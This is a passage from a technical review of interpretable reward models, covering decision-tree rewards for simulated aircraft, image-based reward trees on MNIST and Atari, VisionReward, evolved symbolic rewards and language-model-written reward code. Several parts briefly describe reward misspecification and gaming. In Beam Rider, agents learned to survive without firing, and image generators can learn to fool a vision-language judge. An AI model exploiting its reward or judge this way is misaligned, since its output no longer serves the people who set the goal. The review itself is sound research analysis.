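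These experiments show that small trees can train good agents on simple tasks. They included no neural baseline, so they don't show whether a network would have learned a better reward from the same answers, including on the two tasks where human preferences led to failure.

### Three aircraft tasks

Bewley and colleagues then used a simulated jet that manoeuvres relative to a second aircraft. The agent chooses pitch, roll, yaw and thrust about once a second, and a flight lasts 20 to 25 steps at most. They wrote a true reward for each task and hid it from the learner.

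- In Follow, the second aircraft flies in a straight line, and the agent has to turn round and join it. The reward is minus the sum of the distance, 0.05 times the closing speed and 10 times the angle between the two aircraft's upward axes.
- In Chase, the second aircraft turns at random. The agent should stay 20 units away with the other aircraft in its line of sight and its own wings level. Flying below an altitude of 50 costs 100 per step.
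- In Land, the agent approaches a runway. The reward has eleven gradual terms, such as heading error and g-force, and four fixed penalties, for example for climbing or for touching the ground too early.

For each task, the agent flew 200 times while a program compared 1,000 of the 19,900 possible pairs of flights without error. Bewley and colleagues ran this main experiment ten times for each reward model.

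The neural baseline had three hidden layers of 256 units, or roughly 140,000 weights. It received the same 30 input features as the trees and learned from comparisons collected in the same way, so the experiment mostly isolates the effect of the reward model's form. The training objectives also differed, since the network minimised the Bradley-Terry loss and the tree's splits reduced the number of preference errors.

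The agent used PETS, which plans with a learned model of how the aircraft moves, rather than training a policy network. At each step, PETS tries sequences of ten future actions in that model, scores them with the current reward, and gradually concentrates on the best ones. It then performs the first action and plans again. Bewley and colleagues trained the model beforehand on random flights and kept it fixed, so the agent didn't have to relearn how to fly whenever the reward changed.

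### The cost in return

Bewley and colleagues score each reward model by its oracle regret ratio. An agent that plans with the true reward outperforms random flying by some margin, and the ratio is the share of that margin lost when the agent plans with the learned reward instead.

The table gives the median ratio over ten repeats, with the best of the ten in brackets.

| Task | Neural network | Tree, splits on preference error | Tree, splits on variance |
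|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

The better trees lost 4% to 5% of the achievable gain on Chase and Land and 12% on Follow. Their median was worse than the network's by 0.070 on Chase, 0.036 on Land and 0.120 on Follow.

The rule for choosing splits mattered as much as the choice between a tree and a network. On Follow, splitting on preference error instead of variance (the CART rule) reduced the median ratio by 0.164, which is more than the remaining gap between the tree and the network. An experiment with only the CART rule would have found a much larger performance loss from using a tree. Both rules are greedy, and Bewley and colleagues suggest that a less greedy search might reduce the loss further.

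Where the ratio is negative, Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have been better shaped than the true one. This is plausible because the planner looks only ten steps ahead, and a well-shaped reward can reflect later consequences within those steps.

The bracketed figures come from the best of ten runs, which can only be identified using the true reward. With real pilots the true reward would be unknown, so these figures overstate what a user would get from any of the models, and the median is a better guide. The table omits the worst runs.

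Bewley and colleagues also plotted 500 flights for the best run of each model. The network's flights were almost indistinguishable from those of an agent with the true reward. The better trees did nearly as well, and on Follow their flights looked nearly the same as the network's. In Chase, only eight of the 500 flights went below the safe altitude. The variance-based trees produced more visible failures, including Follow flights that never reached the other aircraft.

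### Better fit, worse flying

On the Follow and Land tasks, the trees that split on preference error predicted the preferences more accurately than the network did, but the agents trained on them flew worse. Bewley and colleagues conclude that reproducing the preferences and learning a good policy are different problems.

Part of the explanation may be how they measured errors. They counted errors on the comparisons used for training, not on held-out pairs, and the trees' splits directly minimised that count. The result shows that a tree with about 20 leaves can fit 1,000 answers well, but not that it would predict new answers better.

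A second measurement is closer to held-out accuracy. For each task, Bewley and colleagues generated 200 separate flights of varying quality and used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well each model's ranking of them agreed with the true ranking. $\tau$ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, it equals twice the preference accuracy minus 1, so a $\tau$ of 0.8 corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The trees had the advantage on the training comparisons, but on this measure, and on the correlation between rewards for single steps, the network was sometimes a little better than the best trees and sometimes no better.

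The tree's constant reward within each leaf probably contributed too. On Follow, the true reward rises with every metre the agent gains on the other aircraft. But if all the action sequences the planner tries stay within the same leaves, the tree scores them equally, so the planner cannot favour the one that gets closer.

The algorithm that optimises the reward can also change which reward model looks best. Bewley and colleagues repeated only one task, Follow, with a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error without a model of the aircraft. It needed about 50,000 flights to match what the planner achieved in 200. The variance-based tree seemed to give the best results in the short runs and the worst in the long runs.

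### Does the gap depend on the true reward?

The gap between tree and network was widest on Follow, the only task whose true reward is a linear function of the features, and narrowest on Land, whose reward has the most terms and jumps. Bewley and colleagues hypothesize that the gap shrinks as the true reward becomes more complex and nonlinear, but say this needs further experiments.

The Follow result agrees with the lower bound on a tree's error for gradual rewards, but the Land result is harder to explain that way. Land's reward is largely a sum of eleven gradual terms, which a tree with 20 leaves should have difficulty fitting unless a few terms dominate. The correlations suggest another reason the gap between the trees and the network narrowed from Follow to Chase to Land. The variance-based trees improved, but the network also got worse, so part of the narrowing came from the network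 having more trouble with a complicated reward.

Results from three tasks aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because the tasks also differ in their goals, starting positions and number of relevant features. A cleaner test would keep the task fixed and change only the true reward.

### Fewer and noisier preferences

People give fewer and less reliable answers than a program. Bewley and colleagues therefore varied four conditions, with five repeats each: the number of comparisons, the number of flights, the rate of wrong answers, and a bias towards the end of a flight.

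Cutting either the comparisons or the flights to a quarter caused no major drop in performance for either kind of model, and more than 1,000 comparisons or 200 flights brought little improvement. Performance fell significantly only once about 20% of the simulated teacher's answers were wrong. The network still did better in most cases, but often by less than in the main experiment. Averaged over the tasks, the gap in regret tended to move in the trees' favour as each condition became harder. The gap in rank correlation did the same, except when the answers were noisy.

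This mostly agrees with the analysis of Dziugaite and colleagues, in which a small model class loses less accuracy when data are scarce. But with limited data the trees only narrowed the gap with neural networks and did not outperform them. The exception for noise also fits poorly with the argument that noisy labels favour simple models.

### What the errors in a tree look like

Bewley and colleagues examined their best Chase tree, which had 17 leaves and a ratio of −0.011. It contained the correct altitude limit of 50 but not the ideal distance of 20, as the smallest distance in any of its tests was 43.3. It also used features that the true reward ignores, such as closing speed. They consider this causal confusion harmless and perhaps useful, because penalizing movement away from the target can guide the agent towards it.

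One leaf was clearly wrong because it gave a high reward for being more than 73 units away. It contained only one step, a poor moment in one of the best flights in the data. That step got a high reward because every step in a flight received equal credit for the flight's quality.

The tree's reward was wrong in several places, but the resulting policy still performed slightly better than planning with the true reward. The missing distance threshold would matter more if a user trained a stronger agent on the finished tree or used it for a task where precise spacing was important.

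### How far the results reach

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) present the method to aviation researchers in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*. Their table has the same figures as the 2022 one, so the paper isn't an independent result. They add that on Chase and Land the spreads of the repeated runs overlapped between networks and trees, which makes the small differences there less certain. They did not use trees trained by gradient descent because such trees combine several features in each test, which makes them far harder to read when there are many features.

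All three papers share a lead author and much of the same code and method, so other groups would need to repeat the comparison before anyone could treat the 4% to 12% loss as typical. The aircraft preferences were entirely synthetic and followed the same model of choice that the learner assumes. Real pilots may judge a flight by its worst moment or disagree with one another. Bewley and colleagues propose studies with real experts, with a separate tree for each expert to show where they disagree.

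Bewley and colleagues used the same $\alpha$ for all tasks, which largely determined the size of the trees, about 20 leaves each time. They think that tuning $\alpha$ for each task might improve performance, but they did not measure how regret changes with the number of leaves. The figures therefore measure the return lost with trees of about this size. Larger trees might lose less return but be harder to read.

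The hand-made features probably helped the trees most. Engineers with experience of aerospace simulation helped design the 30 features, and all three true rewards use only quantities from that list. A tree had to find the right features and thresholds but did not have to combine them into new quantities. The raw state contains the positions of the two aircraft as six separate coordinates. A tree that tests one coordinate at a time would need many leaves to approximate the distance between the aircraft, which a network could learn to compute. The gap between trees and networks would probably have been wider on raw inputs.

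## How do interpretable reward models perform on images?

The reward trees in the aircraft experiments tested quantities that engineers had prepared, such as distance and closing speed. Images don't come with such features, so an ordinary tree would have to test individual pixels.

A tree that tests one pixel at a time would need many tests to recognize the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and each test would mean little alone. The central pixel of these 28 by 28 images is usually bright in a 1 and dark in a 0, but it is also bright in many 3s and 8s, and dark in a 1 drawn a few pixels to the left. Video games are harder still, because a reward model for an Atari game typically receives four successive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values, and the ball or the enemy can be almost anywhere.

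Kalra and Brown also use a tree, but they let every test in it use the whole image. They believe theirs is the first interpretable tree method for learning rewards from images.

### Differentiable reward trees

In an ordinary tree, a test sends each input either left or right. In a differentiable tree, test $i$ sends the input $\mathbf{x}$ left with probability

$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i + b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

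and right otherwise. For an image, $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of pixel values and $\mathbf{w}_i$ has one weight per pixel. The number $b$ shifts the threshold, and a larger $\beta$ pushes the probabilities closer to 0 or 1. A small change in a weight changes the probability slightly, so gradient descent can train the whole tree on the Bradley-Terry loss.

A test on a 28-by-28 image has 784 weights, too many to read as a formula, but a person can arrange them as a picture that shows where ink pushes the image left or right.

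For Atari, Kalra and Brown use a more powerful test. It applies a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image and records how well each location matches them, and then computes a weighted sum of the results. Because of the extra layer, the weights no longer correspond directly to pixels.

The probability $P^\ell(\mathbf{x})$ of reaching leaf $\ell$ is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf has a learned probability distribution $\mathbf{Q}^\ell$ over a list of reward values $\mathbf{R}$, which the designer chooses. Kalra and Brown compare two kinds of leaf:

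- A classification leaf has a list of every permitted reward, such as $(0, 1, 2, 3)$.
- An interpolation leaf has only the lowest and highest reward, such as $(0, 3)$, and can represent any value in between by mixing them.

The soft output averages over all leaves:

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_\ell P^\ell(\mathbf{x})\,\big(\mathbf{Q}^\ell\cdot\mathbf{R}\big).$$

The argmax output uses only the most probable leaf. The output is the leaf's mixed value if it is an interpolation leaf, or the most probable reward on the list if it is a classification leaf.

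For example, a tree might have one test and two interpolation leaves, with rewards from 0 to 3. The left leaf has the distribution $(0.9, 0.1)$, which gives a reward of $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$. The right leaf has $(0.1, 0.9)$, which gives 2.7. If the test sends an image left with probability 0.6, the soft output is $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 2.7 = 1.26$, while the argmax output is 0.3. If the image changes a little and the probability falls to 0.4, the soft output rises to 1.74, while the argmax output jumps to 2.7.

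The two outputs can also disagree about which clip is better. Suppose clip A has three images like the one above, each with a left probability of 0.6, and clip B has one image with a left probability of 0 and two with a left probability of 1.

| Clip | Soft total | Argmax total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.78 | 0.9 |
| B | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The soft output ranks A higher, but the argmax output ranks B higher. Training uses the soft output, so a tree can fit the preferences well and still get some of them wrong when the argmax output supplies the reward. Yet only the argmax output lets a person trace a reward to one path through the tree, because with the soft output every leaf contributes to every reward.

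### CartPole

Kalra and Brown first tried the method without images, on CartPole. The reward models took the cart's position and the pole's angle as inputs. A random policy produced 20-step clips, and a program labelled 2,000 pairs of them using the hidden reward. Kalra and Brown removed the signal that normally ends a run when the pole falls, because it would have leaked information about the hidden reward. The tree had three tests and four classification leaves with possible rewards of 0 and 1. The neural baseline had two layers of 16 units.

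They then trained policies on each reward, with 10 random seeds each. The highest possible return was 200. Policies trained on the argmax tree averaged 200.0, the same as policies trained on the true reward, while those trained on the soft tree averaged 190.9 and those trained on the network averaged 156.3. Three of the network's ten policies seem to have suffered catastrophic forgetting, in which a policy loses a skill it had already learned, so its lower average doesn't show that its reward was less accurate.

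In another version, the cart started between 2.35 and 2.45 units from the centre, around the 2.4-unit limit of the permitted range. Policies trained on the true reward averaged 172.0. The argmax tree's policies fell to 7.7, the soft tree's to 8.8 and the network's to 20.7. The policies trained on learned rewards balanced the pole but let the cart leave the range. Under the random policy, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the limit, so the comparisons contained little information about it.

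Kalra and Brown could see this fault in the tree before training any policy, but they discovered the network's fault only by training policies on it. They plotted the routing probability of each test in the tree against position and angle, and found that the tests depended mostly on the angle, with no clear boundary at 2.4 units. They call the fault a silent misalignment problem because the reward is wrong but the policy still does well under ordinary conditions.

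The CartPole reward depends on only two inputs, so anyone can plot it, even if the model is a neural network. CartPole therefore gives little evidence that a tree makes faults in the reward easier to find. That advantage matters more for images, which have too many inputs to plot the reward against.

### Digit gridworlds

In the next experiments, an agent moves around a grid in which every cell shows a handwritten digit, and the digit's value is the reward. Each move goes in the chosen direction with 80% probability. The reward model takes only the images as input and learns from comparisons between trajectories, which a program labels using each trajectory's total value. The training data don't include the values of individual images.

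The three versions used digits 0–1 on a 5 by 5 grid, digits 0–3 on a 5 by 5 grid, and digits 0–9 on a 10 by 10 grid. Their trees had 1, 3 and 15 tests respectively, all of the simpler kind with one weight per pixel. The neural baseline had two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

The table shows preference accuracy on 25,000 held-out pairs and policy return, averaged over 100 grids, as a percentage of the best possible return. A random policy earned 7% to 8%.

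| Digits | Measure | Interpolation leaves, soft | Interpolation leaves, argmax | Classification leaves, soft | Classification leaves, argmax | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Return | 100.0% | 100% | 92.4% | 82.3% | 98.2% |
| 0–3 | Accuracy | 96.5% | 94.1% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 99.2% |
| 0–3 | Return | 98.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 99.5% |
| 0–9 | Accuracy | 90.8% | 81.8% | 72.7% | 68.5% | 92.4% |
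| 0–9 | Return | 97.3% | 92.9% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 97.7% |

On digits 0–9, the soft tree was only 1.6 points less accurate than the network, and its policies earned almost as much return. The argmax tree was 10.6 points less accurate, but its policies lost only 4.8 points of return. This is probably because the agent mainly has to find the highest digits, so confusing a 3 with a 4 barely lowers its return, though many such mistakes lower accuracy when the test compares pairs of 10-step trajectories.

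The kind of leaf mattered much more than the choice between a tree and a network. On digits 0–3, interpolation leaves improved the tree's return by more than 20 points. With classification leaves, every leaf's most probable reward was either 0 or 3, so the argmax output was wrong for every 1 and 2. Kalra and Brown tried several kinds of regularisation (training penalties that discourage unwanted solutions), but the leaves still failed to specialise. The rule for choosing splits had similarly affected the aircraft trees.

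To read the trees, Kalra and Brown switched each pixel of a blank image on and off and recorded how much the routing probability changed. The resulting heatmaps for digits 0–3 were easy to interpret. The top test separated 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s. Below it, one test separated 1s from 2s using the vertical stroke in the centre, and the other separated 0s from 3s using the middle cusp of the 3. The leaf rewards were close to the true digit values. A tree trained on the correct label of every image produced similar heatmaps, so learning from comparisons did not make the tree noticeably harder to read.

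On the hardest of the three grids, which used digits 0–9, the tree nearly matched the network's return but was harder to understand. Its top test roughly separated digits with more vertical strokes from rounder ones, but some digits, such as 2 and 8, could fall on either side depending on the handwriting. Kalra and Brown acknowledge that it is hard to work out exactly how this tree sorts the digits.

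MNIST is also an unusually easy test for this method. The digits are centred on a plain background, so a single set of pixel weights can act as a template. If the same digit could appear anywhere in a larger image, the template would no longer fit.

### Two Atari games

Kalra and Brown then tested the trees on two Atari games: Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, and Beam Rider, where the player shoots enemy ships. The data and the neural baseline came from T-REX, an earlier method that learns a reward from ranked recordings of mediocre play. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. For most games, Brown, Goo and colleagues recorded 12 playthroughs by partly trained agents, ranked them and trained a network on pairs of short excerpts. The network had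 four convolutional layers and a layer of 64 units, and they hid the score and the number of lives from it.

The Atari trees had three convolutional tests and interpolation leaves with rewards from 0 to 1. Some of their leaves turned out to be unreachable. In Breakout, for example, both lower tests always sent images left, so the tree effectively had two leaves. Kalra and Brown therefore trained a second version with a penalty on lopsided tests. If $\alpha_i$ is the average probability of going left at test $i$, weighted by how often images reach it, the penalty is

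$$-\lambda \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \alpha_i + \log(1-\alpha_i)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Each term is smallest when a test sends half its images each way. It is 0.69 at $\alpha_i = 0.5$ and 2.3 at $\alpha_i = 0.99$.

They trained policies for 10 million steps with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using 10 seeds for each reward. The table gives the interquartile mean of the true game score (the average of the middle half of the results), with the ordinary mean and standard deviation in brackets.

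| Reward model | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft | 12.8 (20.2 ± 34.4) | 94.9 (237.2 ± 322.2) |
| Tree, argmax | 16.6 (50.0 ± 105.3) | 64.1 (189.4 ± 284.6) |
| Tree with penalty, soft | 29.3 (83.5 ± 130.9) | 30.2 (39.9 ± 40.7) |
| Tree with penalty, argmax | 15.0 (51.5 ± 100.6) | 7.6 (107.6 ± 288.2) |
| Neural network (T-REX) | 48.9 (58.3 ± 42.4) | 254.9 (323.1 ± 335.9) |

The best tree reached 60% of the network's score on Breakout and 37% on Beam Rider, measured by interquartile mean. The best argmax tree, the version a person can trace, reached 34% and 25%.

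The ordinary means are more favorable to the trees. On Breakout, the soft tree with the penalty averaged 83.5, compared with 58.3 for the network. A few very high scores raised the tree's average, which is why its interquartile mean is much lower. If the standard deviations describe the spread between seeds, the tree's mean has a standard error of about 41 points, larger than its 25-point lead. The network's lead on Beam Rider in ordinary means is also well within the noise. The experiment suggests that a typical policy trained on a tree did worse than one trained on the network, but the results are too noisy to show precisely how much worse.

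Picking the best of four trees for each game also overstates how well the trees perform, because someone without access to the true score could not have known which version to use. The penalty more than doubled the soft tree's interquartile mean on Breakout but cut it by two thirds on Beam Rider.

### Weak baselines

The neural baseline also did badly. Brown and colleagues originally reported that T-REX scored 221.3 on Breakout and 3,335.7 on Beam Rider. In the later experiment, the network's mean scores were about a quarter of that on Breakout and a tenth on Beam Rider. The recorded Beam Rider games used to train the reward models averaged 686, and no model's policies came close to that score.

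Several differences could explain this. Brown and colleagues trained for 50 million frames with another algorithm, PPO, and reported the best average among three seeds. Kalra and Brown's 10 million steps would be 40 million frames if each step lasted four frames, as is common, so the shorter training may explain only part of the gap. A2C can learn Beam Rider. An agent from the same software library averaged about 2,955, according to *A2C Agent playing BeamRiderNoFrameskip-v4*, a page on Hugging Face, where developers share trained models. This suggests that the learned rewards were a large part of the problem, although the training settings may have differed. A policy trained on the true score would have helped to separate the effects of the rewards and the training, but Kalra and Brown's Atari comparison doesn't include one.

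The weak baseline makes it hard to tell how much return is lost by using trees instead of a network. T-REX had learned far better policies from the same kind of recordings, so a network trained under better conditions might have beaten the trees by a wider margin, though the trees might also have improved.

Two games are also a small sample. T-REX's scores varied greatly across the eight games in its original test, from 32,345.8 points on Q\*bert, about 40 times the score of the best recorded demonstration, to zero on Hero. Testing on a different pair of games could have produced different results for either model.

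Real preferences would also be noisier. When Brown and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare Atari recordings, the most common answer matched the true ranking for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game.

### Finding faults by reading the trees

Heatmaps had given mixed results on Atari in earlier work, so Kalra and Brown used what they call synthetic traces. For each test, they looked at the recorded game states with the highest and lowest probabilities of taking the left branch.

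On Breakout, the tree's top test separated states with many missing bricks from states with few. The tree showed no sign of recognising the ball hitting a brick, which is what scores points. This is causal confusion, since missing bricks accompany a high score but do not earn it. An agent trained on this reward still has a reason to destroy bricks. But if only two leaves are reachable, the argmax reward stops rising once enough bricks are gone, which may have limited the agent's scores.

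On Beam Rider, the tree gave a reward of 1 to states where the player's shot was about to hit an enemy ship, and 0 to states where it had just hit one. A yellow flash marks a destroyed ship. Kalra and Brown found that the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, so the tree had apparently learned to associate the flash with a bad outcome.

This reward would encourage policies to avoid destroying ships, and many did avoid it. Across various seeds, the agents moved to one side of the screen and survived without ever firing. Agents trained on the T-REX network did the same, but the researchers could not find a fault in that network before training policies on it.

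These examples are good evidence that a tree over images can reveal specific errors, but weaker evidence that a user would find them in practice, because Kalra and Brown knew the true reward of every game and so knew what a correct tree should look like. Reading the tree also didn't show how serious a fault was. The faulty CartPole reward led to perfect scores under ordinary conditions, while the Beam Rider reward led to agents that didn't play. Kalra and Brown left repairing the trees and training new policies to future work, so it isn't clear how much return a user could recover by correcting a fault.

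### Shaped rewards and simple rewards

Kalra and Brown conclude that a reward needs to be shaped to perform well but simple to be readable. They got their best results on complex tasks with soft outputs, and they suggest that argmax rewards did worse because they were too sparse.

The Atari results only partly support this. In both games, the best tree used the soft output, and switching it to argmax reduced the interquartile mean from 29.3 to 15.0 on Breakout and from 94.9 to 64.1 on Beam Rider. But for the Breakout tree without the penalty, argmax did slightly better than the soft output.

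The argmax output may also do worse because it is less accurate. On digits 0–9, its accuracy in ranking pairs was 9 percentage points lower than that of the same tree's soft output. Adding potential-based shaping to the argmax reward could distinguish between the two explanations. Shaping should recover much of the lost return if the agents lacked guidance, but it would leave the wrong policy optimal if the reward ranked outcomes wrongly.

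### Readable rewards over named concepts

Another approach is to turn the image into named features and apply a readable reward to those. Its accuracy depends on how well a separate component recognises the features. In *OCALM*, Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues (2024) have a language model write reward code about the objects in Atari games. They take the objects from an extractor that provides ground-truth data, so the experiments don't test whether the method could find them in pixels.

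Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, do start from pixels. Their reward model judges images and videos that other models have generated from a text description. For an image, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) answers 61 yes/no questions about how well it matches the description, its composition, quality and fidelity, and its safety and emotional effect. The reward is a weighted sum of the answers:

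$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{61} w_i \cdot [\text{answer } i \text{ is yes}].$$

Xu and colleagues trained the vision-language model on annotators' answers to such questions about 48,000 images. They then fitted the weights to 44,000 human comparisons using logistic regression, which is the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward.

On HPDv2, an existing set of human preferences between images, VisionReward was 81.7% accurate, compared with 83.5% for the best opaque model and 74.0% for the worst of the four specialised ones. On a new set of 500 image pairs that Xu and colleagues built, VisionReward scored 59.5% when they left out ties, and the best opaque model scored 57.6%. With that few pairs, the standard error is more than two points, so the lead could be due to chance.

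VisionReward had a clear lead only on six-second videos, where it scored 72.1% and the best alternative 62.5%. But that alternative was an image model, which evaluates individual frames and misses motion. On shorter videos, an image model was one point more accurate than VisionReward. The large gap therefore probably has more to do with the models' inputs than with the form of the reward.

Xu and colleagues also used VisionReward to improve generators. They sampled several videos for each description, used the reward to identify the better ones and trained the generator to prefer those. In human comparisons, the resulting video model had a win rate 31.6% higher than one trained with VideoScore, an earlier neural reward model.

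VisionReward's separate scores helped the researchers notice and limit a side effect of training. When they trained a video generator on pairs chosen by total reward, its score for movement fell from 0.053 to 0.034, and its score for matching the description also fell. They then used only pairs in which one video scored at least as high as the other on every dimension. The movement score fell less, to 0.042, the match improved, and the total rose from 4.515 to 4.573. VisionReward produced these scores, so they aren't independent evidence that people would prefer the videos.

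VisionReward is roughly as accurate as opaque models on images, but only its last step, a weighted sum of a vision-language model's answers, is readable. A person can see which answers raised the reward and by how much, but not why the vision-language model gave them. Xu and colleagues didn't compare VisionReward with an opaque reward model built from the same vision-language model and data, so we can't tell how much accuracy the weighted sum loses.

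Developers have begun to use similar questions directly in reinforcement learning. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model answers a checklist of questions with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" during training. Researchers generate the questions for each description before training starts. Anybody can read the checklist, but the image generator can learn to produce images that the vision-language model misreads, and reading the questions would not reveal this.

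## How do reward formulas and reward programs compare with neural rewards?

Formulas and programs can express almost any reward, but a learner has to find the right one. Gradient descent can adjust the numbers in a formula, but it can't turn an addition into a multiplication or insert a missing threshold. Researchers have therefore used evolutionary algorithms to search for reward formulas, and more recently language models that write candidate rewards as code.

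### Evolving a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits some data, finding both the operators and the numbers. The classic method stores each formula as a tree of operations and keeps a population of these trees. In every generation, it gives each tree a fitness score for how well its formula works and discards the lowest-scoring trees. It then creates new trees from the survivors by mutation, which replaces a random branch with a new one, and by crossover, which exchanges branches between two parents.

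Suppose a population for the drone task contains these two formulas, where $d$ is distance, $h$ is altitude and $v$ is speed:

$$-(0.1\,d + v) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\big(h + \text{if}(h<50,\ 5,\ 0)\big).$$

Neither formula is a good reward. But if crossover replaces $v$ in the left-hand formula with the second term of the right-hand one, the result is the toy reward, $-(0.1\,d + \text{if}(h<50,\ 5,\ 0))$. If mutation had instead replaced $v$ with $\cos(h)$, the child would probably have been discarded in the next generation.

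The fitness function determines what the search produces. Sheikh and colleagues used the agent's score in the environment, but a researcher who wanted to fit a reward to preferences could use the negative Bradley-Terry loss instead.

### LISR

LISR (Learned Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards) evolves reward formulas as trees with at most three layers of operations, drawn from 17 operators that include arithmetic, trigonometric functions, maximum, minimum and an if-then-else gate. Each tree provides the reward for one learner, which trains a neural policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. LISR also keeps a set of neural policies that have no reward and improve only by mutation and crossover of their weights. Both groups store their experience in a shared memory, but only the learners with trees train on it.

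LISR scores every policy by summing the environment's own rewards over an episode. At the end of each generation, it ranks all the policies together by this fitness score and picks a champion.

Sheikh and colleagues compared LISR with evolved policies alone, learners with symbolic rewards alone, and Curiosity, an exploration method. Curiosity uses neural networks to generate a bonus for outcomes the agent finds hard to predict, and adds this bonus to the environment's usual step-by-step rewards.

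LISR did substantially better than evolution alone on three of four simulated MuJoCo robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, but not Swimmer), with five seeds and 150 million frames each. Symbolic rewards alone did poorly, though slightly better on three of the four robots than Curiosity, which learned no effective policy on any of them.

LISR also came first on LunarLander, the Atari game Amidar and the Pygame game PixelCopter, and it tied with Curiosity on the Pygame game Catcher. On both Pygame games, the learners with symbolic rewards reached the maximum score without help from the evolved policies. In simulated football, LISR matched the published results of IMPALA, a standard algorithm that trains on step-by-step rewards, when the agent faced an empty goal, but IMPALA did better when three attackers faced a defender and a goalkeeper.

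These results don't show that symbolic rewards are as accurate as neural reward models. Curiosity doesn't model what anyone wants, and it wasn't fitted to the data LISR learned from. Its failure on MuJoCo is also surprising, because it used Soft Actor-Critic, one of the best algorithms available for these robots, with their normal rewards. The curiosity bonus, or the way Sheikh and colleagues combined it with the other rewards, probably hurt learning. They acknowledge that LISR needs much more experience than Soft Actor-Critic.

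LISR also used the true score to select its rewards, and a learner that starts from preferences or demonstrations doesn't have that score. The champion can be an evolved policy, so a win for LISR is not necessarily a win for a policy trained on a formula.

The one formula that Sheikh and colleagues print in full may contribute nothing to learning. It has 22 operations and comes from PixelCopter, a game in which a helicopter has to avoid blocks. The last step returns the smaller of a tenth of the action and a test that equals 1 if two intermediate values match and 0 otherwise. One of these values is minus an absolute value, so it is never positive. The other is either the square of the action or a number of at least 0.1, so it is never negative. They can match only if both are 0, which requires the action to be 0. If the game's two actions are coded as 0 and 1, the reward is therefore 0 for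 both actions in every state. An agent can't learn from a constant reward, so any skill in a policy paired with this formula must then have come from an earlier formula or from selection by game score.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can replace random mutation with sensible edits. Because its training data includes a lot of material on tasks and programming, it is far more likely than random mutation to add an altitude limit to a drone's reward.

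Code as Reward (Venuto et al., 2024) used models that accept images and text to write reward programs, then checked the programs. Both this system and Eureka had information that a learner from demonstrations lacks. According to *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm et al., 2026), Eureka evaluated its programs with the ground-truth reward, and Code as Reward needed a hand-written pipeline and a description of the task or its goal states.

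Sapora and colleagues, most of them at Apple, designed GRACE (Generating Rewards As Code) to work from demonstrations alone. It has four steps.

1. A language model reads some expert trajectories and some from a random policy, and writes a set of Python functions that should give high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others.
2. The search picks a program, with fitter programs more likely to be chosen. It shows the language model the code, some states that the code scores badly and the rewards it gave them, and the model writes a corrected version. After a round of such edits, only the fittest programs remain.
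3. An agent trains on the best program for a limited time. The states it visits join the non-expert examples, because they may include behaviour that earns a high reward without doing the task.
4. The search resumes on the larger dataset.

If a reward separates the examples well but trains a poor policy, the language model also receives complete expert trajectories with their rewards and revises the code so that the reward rises steadily along each trajectory.

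Fitness is the objective of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), an earlier neural method. For a state $s$ in which the policy takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$, let

$$D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a|s)}.$$

$D_r$ is the estimated probability that a state comes from the expert. A program's fitness is the average of $\log D_r$ over expert states plus the average of $\log(1-D_r)$ over other states. Suppose every action has probability 0.5. A program that gives expert states a reward of 2 and other states −2 has a fitness of about −0.31, while one that gives every state 0 has a fitness of about −1.50. GRACE can compare programs without training a policy first, so it can test thousands of them.

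### GRACE on simulated robots

Sapora and colleagues compared GRACE with AIRL and GAIL. Both train a neural network, which serves as the reward model, to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's while the agent learns to fool it. All agents used PPO with the same network design and settings, and the reference agent was trained on the true reward. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of true returns over five seeds.

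| Task | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 10 demos | GAIL, 200 demos | AIRL, 200 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 ± 54 | 2,143 ± 80 | 2,106 ± 76 | 1,902 ± 183 | 2,056 ± 92 | 2,028 ± 82 |
| Walker | 2,675 ± 292 | 2,072 ± 576 | 2,229 ± 600 | 790 ± 90 | 1,982 ± 101 | 2,108 ± 293 |
| Ant | 6,239 ± 237 | 5,707 ± 210 | 6,085 ± 804 | 3,871 ± 408 | 5,521 ± 674 | 4,308 ± 306 |
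| Humanoid | 6,455 ± 302 | 5,809 ± 106 | 5,921 ± 301 | 4,772 ± 251 | 6,521 ± 337 | 6,512 ± 291 |

With 200 demonstrations, the only clear difference between GRACE and GAIL, which uses a neural network, is on Humanoid. GAIL beat the two versions of GRACE there by 712 and 600 points, which is three or more standard errors. On Ant, both versions of GRACE beat GAIL on average, but the scores vary too much between seeds for those leads to be reliable. With Qwen3-Coder, the lead is 564 points and its standard error is about 470. The differences on Hopper and Walker are also too small to be reliable. AIRL did much worse than GRACE on Ant.

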